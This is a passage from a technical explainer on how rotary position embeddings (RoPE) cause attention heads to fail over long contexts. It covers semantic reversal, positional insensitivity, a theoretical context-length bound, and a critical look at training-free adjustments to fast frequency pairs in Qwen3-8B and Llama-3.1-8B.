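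The explanations so far concern angles or distances that a model rarely or never met in training. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that RoPE itself has limits. They prove that as a text grows, attention loses its preference for nearer positions, and a key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different one.

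Wu, Du and Peng developed this into measurements on trained models in September 2026. They define two failures of a single attention head, one of which is semantic reversal. Suppose a query for "country" gives "France" a higher score than "chair" at distance zero. Let D(t) be the score for "France" minus the score for "chair" when both keys are t tokens away. A semantic reversal occurs at any distance where D(t) is negative, since position alone has then reversed the order of the scores. Its frequency is the share of distances in a window of M tokens where this happens.

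Positional insensitivity is the opposite problem, in which moving a key by one token barely changes its score. With a(t) for the score and h_j for the product of query and key in pair j, as before, the response to a one-token shift is

g(t) = |a(t+1) − a(t)| / √(Σ|h_j|²).

The head is insensitive at distance t if g(t) is below a chosen threshold ζ. Dividing by the overall size of the products makes heads with large and small scores comparable.

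Fast pairs cause both failures. A pair that turns by one radian per token can change its contribution by up to 96% of its maximum from one token to the next, while LLaMA's slowest pair changes by about 0.01%. A head therefore needs fast pairs to tell neighboring positions apart. But over a long window, a fast pair's contribution changes sign many times and averages nearly zero. The sum of these contributions behaves much like random noise, which can reverse a head's preference if it is large enough.

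For example, suppose a slow pair contributes 0.8 to D and a fast pair contributes 0.6·cos(t). While the slow pair has barely turned, D stays between 0.2 and 1.4, so the preference never reverses, though the score still changes noticeably from token to token. Once the slow pair has turned by more than 41 degrees, its contribution falls below 0.6 and reversals become possible. Weakening the fast pair would prevent some of them, but it would also make neighboring positions harder to distinguish.

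### The context-length bound

Wu and colleagues count pair j as fast if M·θ_j exceeds a fixed threshold, where M is the window length. Under their practical version of this rule, 34 of Qwen3-8B's 64 pairs are fast at 8,192 tokens and 47 are fast at 131,072. As the window grows, fewer pairs remain steady enough to maintain a preference.

For a given comparison between two keys, there is provably a length M_max beyond which the head must fail in at least one of two ways. Either the preference reverses at more than a tolerated share δ of distances, or the response to a one-token shift stays below ζ throughout the window. The slow pairs contribute less to that response as the length M grows, so the fast pairs must supply a minimum share of the signal for it to reach ζ. A larger share from the fast pairs raises the guaranteed minimum frequency of reversals.

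The theorem assumes that the query, the keys and the RoPE frequencies stay the same at every length, that both requirements apply to the same comparison, and that the scores across distances are close to normally distributed, with a known limit on the error. It covers only a chosen set of window lengths that meet these conditions, and only if the guaranteed minimum of reversals rises from at most δ at the shortest length to above δ at the longest. A length below M_max isn't necessarily safe.

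The bound is also very conservative. If even one pair is too slow to count as fast, the guaranteed minimum number of reversals is zero unless the required response exceeds about 80% of the formula's upper limit. Qwen3-8B's slowest pair takes about 5 million tokens to make a full turn. With the constant in the proof, it counts as fast only in windows of at least about 100 million tokens. The much smaller constant that Wu and colleagues chose from measurements lowers that threshold to about 5 million. The theorem therefore can't explain errors on texts of 16,000 tokens, although a milder form of the same trade-off might.

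Remapping can also move the limit, because the theorem assumes that the frequencies stay fixed as the text grows. If the slow pairs rotate s times more slowly, they preserve a preference over about s times as many tokens. With position interpolation, preferences should therefore reverse about as often as they do within the trained length, but with the loss of local precision already seen in arithmetic. YaRN should avoid most of that loss.

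### Reasoning and retrieval in 49 task settings

Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources, with 2,211 examples per model. The inputs ranged from a few hundred tokens to roughly 16,000, well within both models' windows, so the errors can't come from angles beyond the trained range.

An index from 0 to 100% combines each setting's ranks on two measures, how often preferences would reverse and how strongly scores would respond to a one-token shift. Both measures are calculated from the queries and keys in selected heads. A high value means a setting is relatively more prone to semantic reversal, and a low value means it is relatively more prone to positional insensitivity.

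Reasoning tasks mostly had high values, and retrieval with several keys had low ones. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.66. The main exception was finding the item just before or after a given one in a list, which ranked among the most reversal-prone tasks for Qwen but between 34th and 38th for Llama.

Length accounts for part of this split. Fifteen tasks appear at two lengths, and the longer version has the higher index in all 15 for Qwen and in 13 for Llama. Three reasoning tasks with 500-token contexts fall on the retrieval side in both models. But some difference remains at equal length. At 8,000 tokens, Qwen's index averages 52% on the BABILong reasoning tasks and 30% on retrieval with several keys.

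### Gains from adjusting the fast pairs

The index also determined how Wu and colleagues adjusted each model. For settings in the reversal-prone half, they weakened or removed the fast pairs' contribution, or stopped those pairs from rotating. For the others, they strengthened the fast pairs. They changed only 5% or 10% of the heads and trained nothing. These are some of the larger gains:

| Model and task | Examples | Original accuracy | Best accuracy | Change to fast pairs |
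|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, counting objects, 16,000 tokens | 25 | 4% | 24% | Removed |
| Qwen3-8B, finding conversation topics | 150 | 58% | 66% | Multiplied by 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieving several values (medium) | 80 | 32.5% | 45% | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adjacent list item, 3,000 tokens | 12 | 0% | 25% | Multiplied by 1.75 |

The gains of 20 and 25 percentage points are the best results from a search over several strengths, and Wu and colleagues chose and scored the strengths on the same examples. They say that anyone who wants to use an adjustment should first test it on new examples.

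The samples are also small. Qwen's gain of 20 points means six correct answers instead of one, and Llama's gain of 25 points means three instead of none. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama, but 15 of Qwen's 31 gains were a single extra correct answer. Since each setting had at least three chances to beat the original, random changes alone would produce many such gains.

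Applying one strength to every setting in a group removes most of this advantage. Across the six options that Wu and colleagues first tried on Qwen, the average change in accuracy was between −1.2 and +0.1 points. They also tested each setting only in the direction assigned by the index, so the results don't show that this direction was better than the opposite one. It was probably worse for Qwen's adjacent-item task, since weakening the fast pairs lowered accuracy at 3,000 tokens from 50% to between 25% and 42%.

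### Unused ability or a limit of RoPE

Some of the gains are still evidence of unused ability, because the weights never changed. Qwen's improvement in finding conversation topics is the most convincing, since it was measured on 150 examples and all three strengths in the first round raised accuracy by 6.7 to 8 points. Llama's three correct answers in the adjacent-item task are also unlikely to be guesses if the lists are long. Qwen's object counting is weaker evidence, because the answers are probably small numbers that a model could often guess.

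*WavePrune* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a second, training-free method that limits each RoPE pair to one full turn. The method raised Qwen3-8B's score on the long-text benchmark HELMET from 35.7 to 40.0 and improved four of the five models tested. A gain across a whole benchmark is less likely to come from choosing the best setting for each task.

The case for a built-in limit is strongest when a frozen head uses the same pair of dimensions both to hold a preference and to locate exact positions. Slowing that pair makes the preference steadier but blurs the positions, and leaving it fast does the reverse. No frequency can fully serve both purposes over a long text. The balance can be delicate. In Llama, multiplying the fast contributions by 2.5 in 5% of heads lowered accuracy on the simplest retrieval task with several keys from 99% to 27%.

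This limit applies to a single head, but not necessarily to a whole model. One head can find relevant tokens with slow pairs while another tracks exact positions with fast ones, and later layers can combine their results. Wu and colleagues recommend designing models with this division of labor. In an existing model, a remapping that treats each head separately could exploit any such division that arose in training, which a single set of frequencies for all heads can't do.
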